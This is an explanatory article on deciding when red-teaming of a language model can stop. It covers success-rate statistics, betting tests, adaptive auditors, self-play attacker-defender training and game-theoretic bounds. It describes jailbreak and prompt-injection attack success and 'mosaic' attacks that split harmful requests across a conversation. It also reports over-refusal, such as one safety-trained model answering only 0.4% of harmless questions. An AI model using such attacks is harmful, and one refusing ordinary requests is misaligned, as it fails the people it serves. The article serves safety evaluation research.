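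The history of fuzzing supports his point. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that in December 2024 a researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a multimedia framework used on Linux desktops that had been fuzzed continuously for seven years. Only two fuzzers were active, and they reached about 19% of the code. A critical bug in the Ubuntu operating system's default document viewer survived because it was in a supporting library that the fuzzing build left out. No estimate based on the fuzzers' own results could have covered code they never ran.

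### How grouping, learning and patching distort the estimates

The estimates depend on how the tester groups successful attacks into kinds. For the 16 successes in round three, a tester who counts every distinct wording as its own kind gets f₁ = 16 and f₂ = 0. The estimated chance of a new kind is then 0.8%, the same as the overall success rate, and the version of Chao1 for f₂ = 0 gives f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 = 120 unseen kinds. A tester who groups all 16 together as "tricked by an email" gets zero for both estimates. The team should write down its grouping rule before the round and base it on what a patch could plausibly fix.

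Grouping also goes wrong when one attempt can belong to several kinds. If a single reply leaks a salary, a home address and a bank account for the first time, a naive count adds three new kinds for one event. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe the same problem in software testing, where one unusual input may run a thousand lines of code that no other input has run. In their illustration, the 100th input raises the number of elements seen once from 4 to 1,021, and the Good-Turing formula then gives 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the inputs that contain at least one such element, which gives 3/100. On eight real programs, this estimator's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. A tester who stopped at a chosen risk level would have wasted about seven times as much time using Good-Turing.

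That error makes testers too cautious, but an attacker that learns can make the estimates too optimistic. Good-Turing assumes that every observation comes from the same distribution. Modern "greybox" fuzzers break this assumption by design. *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) explains that when an input reaches new code, a greybox fuzzer adds it to the pool from which it builds later inputs. The chance of hitting a particular bug therefore rises during the campaign. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the true risk in such campaigns. An engineer who relied on them to decide when to stop might need to continue for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended risk level.

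Automated red-teamers often learn from earlier attempts in the same way, so they are more effective at the end of a round than they were on average. Böhme and colleagues developed estimators that correct for this bias in fuzzing, but they would need testing before use on language models. A simpler precaution is to let the attacker learn as much as it can, then freeze it and use only a fresh batch of attempts for the count. Each attempt can still involve many drafts and revisions, as long as it starts from the same frozen state.

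Patching breaks the assumption even more. The nine kinds and the 0.25% describe the assistant in round three. A patch may remove several unseen kinds along with the known ones, or it may create new kinds. The forecast of about five successes in the next round depended on an assumption about the patch, and only a new round can check that forecast.

### Testing by betting

A team that wants to check results as they arrive needs a test that stays valid no matter how often the team checks. One approach is to treat the test as a series of bets.

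Imagine a bettor who doubts the claim that the attacker succeeds on at least 0.6% of attempts, and thinks the true rate is nearer 0.1%. The bettor starts with a stake of 1. After every attempt, the stake is multiplied by the probability of the result under the 0.1% rate, divided by its probability under the 0.6% rate:

- after a failed attack, by 0.999/0.994, or about 1.00503;
- after a successful attack, by 0.001/0.006, or one sixth.

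If the true rate is exactly 0.6%, these gains and losses cancel on average, because 0.994 × 1.00503 + 0.006 × 1/6 = 1. If the rate is higher, the bettor loses on average. A large stake is therefore evidence that the rate is below 0.6%. By Ville's inequality, if the true rate is 0.6% or more, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. So the team can check after every attempt and stop as soon as the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is below 0.6%. Statisticians call this kind of running stake an e-process.

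With no successful attacks, the stake reaches 20 after about 597 attempts, since 1.00503^597 ≈ 20. Each success divides the stake by six, and recovering that loss takes about 357 more clean attempts, so a version with three successes could still pass after about 1,670 attempts. A fixed test whose results nobody may check early needs 498 clean attempts to support the same limit. The betting test needs about 100 more, but it allows checking at any time and has a clear rule for what to do after a success.

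The alternative of 0.1% affects how quickly a safe version passes, but not the 5% guarantee. A version with a true rate of 0.1% would pass after about 930 attempts on average. A version with a true rate of 0.4% also meets the limit, but it would pass only about 28% of the time, however long the test ran, because the bettor has staked too much on a much lower rate. The team has to choose the alternative before it sees any results.

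The same idea can be used in reverse to end a bad round early. Suppose a second bettor thinks the rate is 5% rather than 0.6% or less. Each success multiplies this bettor's stake by more than eight, so two successes within the first 29 attempts are enough to bring it to 20. The team could then stop attacking the failed version and start patching it.

If the attacker changes during the test, the 5% guarantee still holds, but the claim is weaker. The first bettor then rejects only the hypothesis that *every* attempt, given all that came before it, had at least a 0.6% chance of success. An attacker that stops finding new attacks and sends 600 weak emails would lead the bettor to reject this hypothesis, but the result would show nothing about the attacker's better emails. The team still needs the frozen attacker to make a claim about a definite success rate.

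### A fresh test for every version

The bettor's stake applies to only one version of the assistant, so it must be reset to 1 after a patch. Reruns of old attacks can't count towards the new test, because the developer built the patch to stop exactly those attacks.

Restarting the test for each new version gives the company repeated chances to pass an unsafe model by luck. If each of ten unsafe versions has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes may again be as high as 40%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the company has to divide that 5% among the versions. The chance of any false pass can't exceed the sum of these shares, even if each patch depends on everything the team has learned so far.

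A company that will test at most five versions can give each one an allowance of 1%. This also makes it valid to stop at the first clean round. With a 1% allowance, a clean round of 2,000 attacks supports a limit of 0.23%, since (1 − 0.0023)^2,000 ≈ 0.01. The right limit for the email assistant is 0.23%, because the company tested it five times and would have released it after any clean round. The 0.15% limit would be right only if the company had decided from the start to judge round five alone.

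If the number of versions isn't known in advance, the allowances can shrink with each version. For example, giving version j an allowance of 5%/(j(j + 1)) keeps the total within 5% however many versions follow. The betting test for version j then needs a stake of 20 × j(j + 1), the reciprocal of the allowance.

| Version | Allowance | Stake needed | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | about 735 |
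| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | about 954 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 600 | about 1,275 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | about 1,534 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 202,000 | about 2,435 |

The number of clean attempts required grows slowly from one version to the next because the stake grows exponentially with the number of clean attempts. The hundredth version needs only about three times as many as the first. There is little reason to skip this correction when automated attempts are quick to run, but the extra attempts become a burden when each one needs an hour of computing or an expert's judgement.

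Changing the system prompt, adding a filter rule or giving the assistant a new tool creates a new version, just as retraining the model does. If the company counts only retrained models, its allowance will leave out most of the chances for a version to pass by luck.

### An auditor that chooses its own targets

The tests so far assume that every attack has the same success rate. But a human or automated tester usually looks for weak spots and adjusts after each result. Zhou and colleagues extended testing by betting to this case. They call the tester an auditor and define a failure mode as a sufficiently common group of inputs on which the system's average score falls below a threshold.

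The method places two bets. The first is against the hypothesis that the system has no failure mode, and winning it shows that the system isn't robust. The second is against the hypothesis that this auditor will have found a failure mode by its m-th observation and will keep sampling from failing groups after that. Winning this bet means the system passes the audit. Testing stops when either stake reaches 20, which limits the error rate to 5%.

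The second bet can't start before observation m. Zhou and colleagues prove that any valid test that passes a system earlier would do no better than chance, because the auditor might still find a weakness in its remaining observations. The value of m therefore sets how hard the auditor has to try. They suggest a higher m for risky uses, or one that matches the number of cases an ordinary user might try.

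The main experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and a simulated model that did badly on chemistry, to varying degrees. The required accuracy was 85%, a failure mode had to cover at least 5% of questions, and the auditor could check at most 250 answers. Each setting had 100 runs. An adaptive auditor, which retrained a small predictor of the model's accuracy after every answer, found the weakness much more often than auditors with a fixed plan. The best betting method updated its estimate of the failure rate as it went and allowed for an initial period in which the auditor was still learning. An auditor given the location of the weakness in advance needed only 15 to 25 observations.

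More worryingly, the weaker auditors often passed systems that had a real failure mode. The statistics were still correct, because the second bet concerns only whether that particular auditor would find a weakness, and it would not have. A pass is evidence that no failure mode exists only if the auditor is certain to find a failure mode eventually if there is one, and even then the proof holds only in the limit as m grows without bound. Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming general robustness when the auditor is weak.

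They also tried the method on a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With the threshold at 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with the lowest agreement without being told which category a case belonged to.

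For the email assistant, the headline figure of 20 observations would be misleading because it depends on an 85% threshold and a large failure mode. Each correct answer multiplies the passing stake by at most 1/0.85, so a pass takes at least 19 correct answers from observation m onwards. With a threshold of 99.4%, equivalent to a 0.6% attack success rate, the minimum is 498. A group that makes up less than the chosen share of inputs, such as one odd phrase that always works, does not count as a failure mode. If the auditor writes its own test cases, as most red-teamers do, that share refers to what the auditor tends to write. Zhou and colleagues say the result then has to be read in terms of the auditor's own generator.

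### Stopping when the estimate is precise

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has released a tool with a different aim. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, which ends an evaluation once further trials would barely change the measured score. It repeatedly computes a credible interval, a range that contains the true score with a stated probability, given the data and a prior assumption. By default, it stops when the 97% interval is less than five percentage points wide. It may stop earlier if the interval is barely shrinking.

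Pilditch tested optstop on nine combinations of task, scoring method and performance level, each with about 200 items and ten runs per item. For each combination, he completed nearly all of the 2,000 planned trials and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the score by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Satisfying this rule shows that the risk estimate is precise, but not that the risk is low. An assistant that leaks data on half of all attempts would satisfy it once the estimate of 50% was precise enough. Optstop is therefore useful early in a loop, when a team needs to learn with few attempts that the success rate is around 12% and then start patching.

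It is much less suited to the final rounds, where the success rate is near zero. Pilditch added a safeguard for this case. When the measured score is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold, so the actual width has to be under one percentage point. In a simulation with a realised success rate of 0.65%, testing without the safeguard stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard, it ran for 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But an interval one percentage point wide still can't distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.6%, and these rates imply very different risks of a breach over the 1,000 tries in the looser attacker bound.

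The default model also assumes that every item has a success rate of at least about 0.25%, so its estimated average cannot fall below that, even after a million attempts with no successes. In simulations at moderate performance levels, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, and Pilditch cautions that coverage may suffer near 0% and 100%. The safeguard applies only to low scores, so a team that records "attack blocked" as a success would have a score near 100% and would switch the safeguard off without noticing.

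Pilditch argues that repeated looks are not a problem because Bayesian conclusions depend on the data and the prior, not on the reason for stopping. This is a fair answer to the puzzle of the first clean round, but it makes the conclusion depend heavily on the prior. Suppose a team's record suggests that nine in ten of its patched versions still have a success rate of 0.6%, and that the tenth is perfectly safe. After 500 clean attempts, there is still a 31% chance that the team has one of the bad versions. Optstop's default prior is centred on a 50% success rate and does not include such a record. Optstop's validity also requires that the order of the observations be irrelevant. Pilditch notes that this condition may fail when test items are selected adaptively, as they are by an attacker that learns from its failures.

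## What an equilibrium would guarantee

Attack counts support claims only about the attacker that produced them. Game theory supports the stronger claim that if the loop reaches an equilibrium and certain conditions hold, no prompt will draw an unsafe answer. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves such a theorem for Self-RedTeam, a method that trains one language model as both attacker and defender.

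The theorem's guarantee is strong mostly because it allows the defender to refuse an input. In the earlier mail filter example, the developer had no way to reject an email, and the attacker still won 30% of the time at equilibrium, when the filter tossed a coin to decide whether to look for commands or for pleas.

### The game and the proof

In Self-RedTeam's game, the attacker writes a prompt and the defender answers it. A judge, which is another trained model, gives the defender a reward between −1 and 1, and the attacker gets the opposite. An unsafe answer scores −1. A safe answer scores at least 0, with more for a useful one, and a plain refusal scores exactly 0. If V(A, D) is the defender's average reward when attacker strategy A meets defender strategy D, the objective is

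min over A, max over D, of V(A, D).

The attacker tries to minimize V and the defender tries to maximize it. At an equilibrium (A\*, D\*), no other attacker could push V lower against D\*, and no other defender could push it higher against A\*.

Theorem 1 states that at an equilibrium, the defender's answer to every prompt scores at least 0 and is therefore safe. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose some prompt x draws an unsafe answer from D\*, which scores −1.
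2. An attacker that always sent x would hold the defender's average reward to −1.
3. A\* must do at least as well as that attacker, or it would gain by switching. So V(A\*, D\*) is −1.
4. A defender that refused everything would score 0 against A\*.
5. The defender would therefore gain by abandoning D\*, so the pair was not an equilibrium after all.

Because the argument holds no matter how hard x is to find, its conclusion extends to prompts nobody has tried, unlike any conclusion drawn only from a count of failed attacks.

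### What the proof depends on

The proof holds only if the judge is correct, the attacker can send any prompt, a refusal scores zero, and the defender can carry out the safe policy.

"Safe" in the theorem means safe according to the judge. If the judge misses some kind of harmful answer, the defender can give that answer at equilibrium without penalty. Liu and colleagues checked whether their model had merely learned to exploit errors in its judge, a classifier called WildGuard. They retrained one model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, kept WildGuard for grading, and found that eight of eleven safety scores improved further. This is good evidence against simple exploitation of the judge, but the theorem requires a judge that misses no harmful answers.

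The attacker's freedom to change independently is a bigger problem, because Self-RedTeam uses the same weights for both roles. At an equilibrium, neither side could gain by changing alone, but with shared weights, changing one side changes the other. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) show in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that an update meant to improve the defender also changes the attacker, which can weaken the pressure on the defender. When they trained the two roles separately, their attackers had a success rate about 10% higher against Self-RedTeam's defenders than Self-RedTeam's own attackers did.

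Liu and colleagues saw a related effect in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which refused to write an attack in 25% of sampled cases when playing the attacker. Alibaba's Qwen models almost never did. Liu and colleagues defend the shared model as cheaper to train, and point out that the attacker only serves to strengthen the defender. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) instead trains an attacker alongside a collection of separate defenders.

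The proof's requirement for the defender seems easy to meet, since almost any model can learn to refuse everything, but this is also the guarantee's main weakness.

### Safety through refusal

Suppose the mail filter gets a third setting that blocks every email. If blocking costs nothing, the developer will always choose it, and the attacker's success rate falls from 30% to zero. Now suppose each blocked email costs the company 40% as much as a successful attack. Tossing the coin costs only 30% as much on average, so the developer goes back to it, and the attacker's success rate returns to 30%. Both outcomes are equilibria of their respective games, which differ only in the cost of blocking an email.

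Theorem 1 guarantees the defender a score of only 0, so a useless defender can satisfy it. La Malfa and colleagues prove that the game's equilibria range from a defender that always refuses to an "oracle" that answers every prompt as helpfully as safety allows. Always refusing is an equilibrium strategy when the attacker sends only prompts for which no safe answer would score above 0. The defender then can't gain by answering, and the attacker can't lower the defender's score by changing the prompts.

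*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to whole conversations. In its game, the defender loses a point if a malicious conversation ends in harm and scores 0 otherwise, so always refusing is optimal against every attacker. The paper proposes a better target: among the defenders that never fail, choose the one that is most helpful in its worst case.

A defender can come close to the useless extreme in practice. Liu and colleagues compared their method with LLM-LAT, another form of safety training, on Llama-3.1-8B. LLM-LAT cut the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to 2.3% for disguised prompts and 0% for plain ones. But the share of harmless questions the model answered on XSTest, a test for wrongful refusals, fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. A team that looked only at attack success would have ranked this model among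 the best in the comparison.

### The rewards used in training

Self-RedTeam's training discourages blanket refusal. Half of the requests given to the attacker are harmless, and the attacker also wins if it tricks the defender into refusing one of those. The reward has a part for harm, worth h, and a part for correct refusal, worth f:

| Prompt | Defender's answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + f |
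| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − f |
| Harmless | Safe, helpful answer | h + f |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − f |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −h + f |

A refusal no longer scores 0, but the proof still works if h is larger than f, because refusals then always score above 0 and harmful answers always score below 0. If h and f were equal, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt would score 0 and count as safe under the theorem.

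The attacker and defender also earn points for following a set format, and the attacker earns points for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. One side can gain these extra points without the other losing any, so the game is no longer zero-sum. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues therefore treat them as limits on each side's strategies. An attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, for instance, and a defender must not refuse them. They conclude that the theorem applies "verbatim" to this restricted game.

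The original proof doesn't carry over directly, because both of the strategies it relies on break the new rules. An attacker that always sends x never writes a harmless prompt, and a defender that refuses everything also refuses harmless prompts. The proof still works for harmful prompts if the attacker sends x only when the game requires a harmful prompt and the defender refuses only harmful prompts. But that defender must be able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is most of what safety training is meant to achieve.

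Sometimes no such defender exists. *Reflections and Fragments* studies "mosaic" attacks, which split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions spread over a conversation. The final question may be identical to one an honest user would ask. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a defender that sees only the current message cannot both prevent all such attacks and help that honest user. In general, remembering a fixed number of recent messages is not enough either. A running record of what matters for safety can work under further assumptions, but an exact record may need a number of states that grows exponentially with the number of relevant fragments.

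In practice, training can't enforce the rules exactly, so it penalises violations. Liu and colleagues cite a standard result that sufficiently heavy penalties bring the solution within a bounded distance of the restricted game's equilibrium, but they don't calculate the bound. Training also penalises the model for drifting from its original version, and the main variant mixes in training on ordinary conversation, but the appendix covers neither. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), by other researchers, drops the zero-sum assumption.

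### Why the theorem can't tell a developer when to stop

The theorem applies only at an exact equilibrium. It has no weaker version for a loop that stops slightly early, and a developer can't easily check whether the loop has reached equilibrium.

To show that round five reached an equilibrium, the company with the email assistant would have to show that no other attacker could do better than the current one, which failed in all 2,000 attempts. That means showing that no email works, which is the conclusion the theorem was supposed to provide.

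Liu and colleagues accept much of this. They write that exact equilibrium and zero harm are hard to achieve in practice, and that the theorem describes the endpoint of training. They add in an appendix that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training converges to an equilibrium. This is a fair reply to the charge of overclaiming. The theorem gives a reason to train attacker and defender together, but not a rule for when to stop red-teaming.

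Descriptions of the result can omit the condition that training must first reach the equilibrium. For example, Jaques (2025), a senior author of the paper, gave a talk called *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*. Its published summary states that equilibrium theory gives the defender guarantees against any adversarial prompt, but does not mention this condition.

### Safe on average or safe every time

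The proof of Theorem 1 treats the defender as if it gave one fixed answer to each prompt. A real language model can answer the same prompt safely on one try and unsafely on the next. For such a defender, the same steps prove only that the *average* reward at each prompt is at least 0.

An average reward that satisfies the theorem can still include many unsafe answers. Suppose that for some prompt a safe, useful answer scores 0.5, an unsafe answer scores −1, and the defender gives an unsafe answer a quarter of the time. The average reward is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.125, which satisfies the theorem. This can happen at a true equilibrium. If the attacker can hold the defender to 0 with other prompts, it has no reason to send this one, so the defender loses no reward by handling it badly. A real user who sent it would get an unsafe answer one time in four.

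Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, close this gap with a stricter kind of equilibrium. They treat the game as sequential, with the defender moving after it has seen the prompt. In a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Their proof takes one prompt at a time:

1. A refusal scores at least 0, so the best score available at this prompt, M, is also at least 0.
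2. If the defender sometimes gave an answer that scored below M, its average would be below M.
3. It could then do better by always giving an answer that scores M, so it was not responding as well as possible.
4. Every answer the defender might give therefore scores exactly M, and is safe.

In the example, the defender would have to give the useful answer every time, which would raise its average from 0.125 to 0.5. The guarantee now covers each sampled answer. MAGIC's own reward also meets the condition on refusals, because a refusal earns 1.5 points on a harmful request and 0.5 on a harmless one.

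The stronger conclusion comes from a much stronger assumption, that the defender always picks the best-scoring answer. Such a defender will never pick an unsafe answer, provided that it can refuse. That assumption covers nearly everything a developer would want to know. The proof never uses the attacker's half of the equilibrium, so it would work just as well if there were no attacker.

An ordinary language model can't meet the assumption exactly, because it gives every possible string of words some probability, however small, unless the developer restricts how it samples. Wen and colleagues themselves call an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium generally intractable for large language models. MAGIC approximates one by training the defender and the attacker in turn, keeping one frozen while the other trains.

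### What the trained defenders could withstand

Both methods made models considerably safer, whether or not their theorems hold. Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 26,000 requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. For the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests fell from 74.2% to 37.2%. The model answered 96.3% of XSTest's harmless questions, slightly more than before.

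The most informative baseline is a defender that had the same conversation training but faced fixed attacks. Its rate was 50.5% for the 14B model, so the adapting attacker helped. The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. On HarmBench's disguised prompts, self-play was slightly worse than fixed attacks for both Qwen2.5-7B (16.1% versus 15.9%) and Llama-3.1-8B (14.4% versus 13.7%).

Self-play also made the attacker less repetitive. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86% of its attacks used the same main tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. This variety would make the attacker a better tester even if self-play never came near an equilibrium.

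MAGIC uses separate models for the two roles and first teaches the attacker from examples of 20 rewriting strategies. Wen and colleagues compared it with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B. The last three attacks in the table adapt to the target:

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, disguised requests: success per prompt | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| HarmBench, disguised requests: success per prompt | 36.3% | 23.7% | 5.5% |
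| PAIR: success per goal | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| AutoDAN-turbo: success per goal | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |
| X-Teaming, several turns: success per goal | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |
| XSTest: harmless questions answered | 94.0% | 90.4% | 94.5% |

MAGIC has the lowest attack success rate in every row, but AutoDAN-turbo still succeeded against it on more than half of the goals. The figures also depend on the judge. Wen and colleagues graded the WildJailbreak prompts with Qwen3Guard and measured a failure rate of 70.1% for the original model, while Liu and colleagues reported 86.4% for the same model and benchmark.

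MAGIC's ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, show that the game did more for helpfulness than for safety. A defender trained against a frozen attacker complied with 12.7% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, compared with 19.8% for full MAGIC. But it answered only 81.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 94.5%. Full MAGIC training made the larger Qwen2.5-14B safer but less helpful. Its WildJailbreak failures fell from 58.3% to 7.6%, but its XSTest compliance fell from 93.6% to 88.8% and its score on AlpacaEval, which tests general helpfulness, fell from 38.1% to 31.0%.

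### How far from equilibrium were they?

Neither paper measured this. Measuring it directly would mean freezing the final defender, training a new attacker against it and recording how much more that attacker achieves. In both papers, training instead ended at step 200 of a 300-step schedule.

Liu and colleagues point out that their defender's success at avoiding harmful answers stabilised near 100% during training, and take this as a sign that it was approaching the safe region. But the theorem also implies that if even one prompt draws an unsafe answer, the pair is not at equilibrium. By that test, the 14B defender was far from equilibrium, because it failed on 37.2% of WildJailbreak's 2,000 disguised harmful requests, or about 740 prompts, each of which the attacker could have sent in the game. Multi-turn attacks such as X-Teaming succeeded on 62% to 80% of goals against the three Qwen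 defenders, but these successes don't rule out equilibrium in the same way because the game has only one turn.

For MAGIC, Wen and colleagues saved attackers and defenders at different stages of training and tested them against one another on 320 HarmBench requests. They found that the results levelled off, and they describe the game as having reached an equilibrium. But all the attackers came from the same training run, so the plateau may only mean that training had stopped improving this particular attacker.

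Another of their experiments supports that reading. They gave MAGIC's attacker and an untrained Qwen2.5-7B one try at each of 600 harmful requests. Against the original Qwen model, the trained attacker succeeded on 58% of requests and the untrained one on 37%. Against MAGIC's defender, the rates were 9% and 10.5% respectively. That difference is only nine requests and could be chance, but an attacker that had learned a best response to this defender should easily match an untrained one. If GPT-4o, which judged the test, was right about even one of these successes against MAGIC's defender, the defender was not at a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

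Some developers use a plateau as a stopping rule without calling it an equilibrium. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) selects the version of the defender from the point where the attacker's reward stops changing, because further training could overfit the defender to that attacker's narrow set of strategies. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but it does not bound what a different attacker could do. The earlier *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) aimed instead to approximate an equilibrium and reduce exploitability, the amount a best-responding attacker could still gain.

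## Stopping at an approximate equilibrium

A developer can't easily show that a loop has reached the exact equilibrium the theorems require, so stopping close to one is a more realistic aim. Game theorists have algorithms that track how much each side could still gain by changing its strategy, and a developer could stop the loop once the attacker's possible gain is small. But measuring this gain requires finding the best remaining attack.

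### The double oracle algorithm

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the double oracle algorithm for a robot that has to cross a building past hidden sensors. The robot chooses a path and its opponent chooses where to put the sensors. Considering every path and placement would take too long, so the algorithm starts with one strategy for each side and adds others as needed. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response.

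In an attack-and-patch loop, each iteration would go like this:

1. Solve the game among the attacks and defences known so far. The solution is usually a mix for each side, such as using one filter setting 60% of the time and another 40%.
2. Search the whole attacker class for the attack that does best against the defender's mix.
3. Search all available defences for the one that does best against the attacker's mix.
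4. Add both to the lists of known strategies, or stop if neither improves on what is already there.

The two searches also give upper and lower limits on the value of the full game, which is the attack success rate when both sides play as well as possible. The value is at most the success rate of the best attack on the current defence, since no other attack beats that defence more often. It is at least the rate at which the current attackers succeed against the best defence against them. McMahan and colleagues suggest stopping when the gap between these limits falls below a chosen tolerance.

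They prove that the algorithm reaches an equilibrium if the number of strategies is finite, because it would eventually include all of them. In their experiments it needed far fewer strategies. On a map of 94 by 79 cells with 136 possible sensor placements, it finished in 30 iterations and about 10 seconds, while solving the whole game at once took 47 minutes.

### What happens when the search misses an attack

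Suppose a mail filter has two settings and there are three possible attacks. The figures are invented.

| Attack | Success rate against setting 1 | Success rate against setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0% | 30% |
| A2 | 30% | 0% |
| A3 | 20% | 60% |

If the algorithm starts with setting 1 and A1, and both searches are perfect, it proceeds as follows:

| Iteration | Known settings | Known attacks | Value among known strategies | Upper limit, from the best attack | Lower limit, from the best defence |
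|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A1 | 0% | 30% (A2) | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | A1, A2 | 30% | 30% (A2) | 0% |
| 3 | 1, 2 | A1, A2 | 15% | 40% (A3) | 15% |
| 4 | 1, 2 | A1, A2, A3 | 25.7% | 25.7% (A2 or A3) | 25.7% |

In iteration 3, the defender uses each setting half the time, which holds A1 and A2 to 15%. But A3 succeeds on half of 20% plus half of 60%, or 40% of attempts. Once the developer knows about A3, the best mix uses setting 1 with a probability q that makes A2 and A3 equally successful:

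30% × q = 20% × q + 60% × (1 − q).

This gives q = 6/7 and a success rate of 25.7%.

If the search misses A3, the algorithm stops at iteration 3. The best attack found so far succeeds 15% of the time, and no defence can do better against the known attacks, so the gap appears to be zero. But the defence is exploitable by 14.3 points, because A3 succeeds against it 40% of the time and the equilibrium value is 25.7%.

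Moving from an even mix to 6/7 on setting 1 lowers the worst-case success rate from 40% to 25.7%, but raises A2's success rate from 15% to 25.7%. A developer who reruns the old attacks after this patch might therefore think that it had broken something.

The result also applies only to the mix. If the developer ships setting 1 alone, A2 succeeds 30% of the time, and if it ships setting 2 alone, A3 succeeds 60% of the time. Similarly, when a loop produces a mix of several models, deploying only the newest may give a higher attack success rate than the one the algorithm calculated.

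### The central bound

Let s be the success rate of the best attack that the search finds against the final defence, and let b be the success rate of the best attack in the attacker class. If the search always comes within e of the best, then s is at least b − e. Therefore

b ≤ s + e.

The true worst-case success rate in the class is at most s + e. In the example, the best attack the search found succeeds 15% of the time (s = 15%), but it missed one that succeeds 40% of the time, so e must be at least 25 percentage points. A search guaranteed to come within 10 points of the worst case could not have stopped before finding an attack that succeeds at least 30% of the time.

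Exploitability is less useful than s + e for deciding whether to release a model, because it measures only the distance from the best achievable defence. The filter has zero exploitability at the correct mix, but a quarter of attacks still get through.

Both s and e have to be small for the bound to be useful. After the email assistant's clean fifth round, the 95% limit on the automated attacker's success rate was 0.23%. If the search could have missed an attacker with a success rate five percentage points higher, the worst-case rate in the class could be as high as 5.23%. Another 20,000 clean attempts by the same attacker would barely change that figure, because they would reduce only the uncertainty about s.

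The bound also covers only the class the search is supposed to cover. Suppose A3 requires an attachment and the attacker bound allows only text. With a perfect search (e = 0), the company could correctly report a worst case of 15% for text-only attackers, but anyone able to attach a file would still succeed 40% of the time. These rates are per attempt, so the company also has to account for the number of tries an attacker gets.

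### Training an attacker to do the search

A developer can't check every email an attacker might write. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) generalised double oracle to games too large for an exact search. Its method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), uses reinforcement learning to train a new strategy against the opponent's current mix. It then estimates the payoffs by playing the new strategy against the existing ones, and recalculates the mix. In red-teaming, a developer would keep a population of attacking models and a population of defending models, and train each new model against a mix of its opponents.

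Training against a mix helps prevent a cycle in which a defender learns to stop the newest attacker and forgets how to stop an older one. But Lanctot and colleagues warn that a strategy trained only against an equilibrium mix may do badly in situations the mix never produces, so they give every known strategy at least a small chance of being selected.

PSRO replaces exact calculations with approximations in several places. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) notes that implementations rarely solve even the game among known strategies exactly. The approximate search for attacks matters most for the bound. A proven limit on its error would give a corresponding limit on the distance from equilibrium, but reinforcement learning has no proven error limit.

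Using exploitability as the stopping rule does not avoid this problem. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) explains that researchers often stop PSRO according to how much each player could gain by switching strategy. They can calculate this gain exactly only in small games with discrete choices, and in larger games they have to estimate it by training another best response. A training method that missed A3 during the loop may well miss A3 again when the developer uses that method to measure exploitability.

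### How far a search can fall short

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured this error in games with known answers. They trained an opponent to beat a fixed player and compared its winnings with the maximum possible. In a simplified form of two-player poker, they also tested an older search method that relied on rules specific to poker:

| Fixed player | Learned opponent: share of maximum winnings | Poker-specific search: share of maximum winnings |
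|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each method did badly against a player that the other exploited almost fully. A tester who ran both and kept the better result would have recovered at least 98.9% of the maximum every time. This supports using several quite different attack methods on the same version of a system, since one may find weaknesses that another misses.

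The table also shows that e depends on both the defence and the search method. A developer could estimate e by planting weaknesses of known severity in practice systems and measuring how close its attacker comes to exploiting them fully. But an attacker that achieves nearly all of the possible gain against a practice system could still miss a third of it against the real one, as the learned opponent did against the player who always calls.

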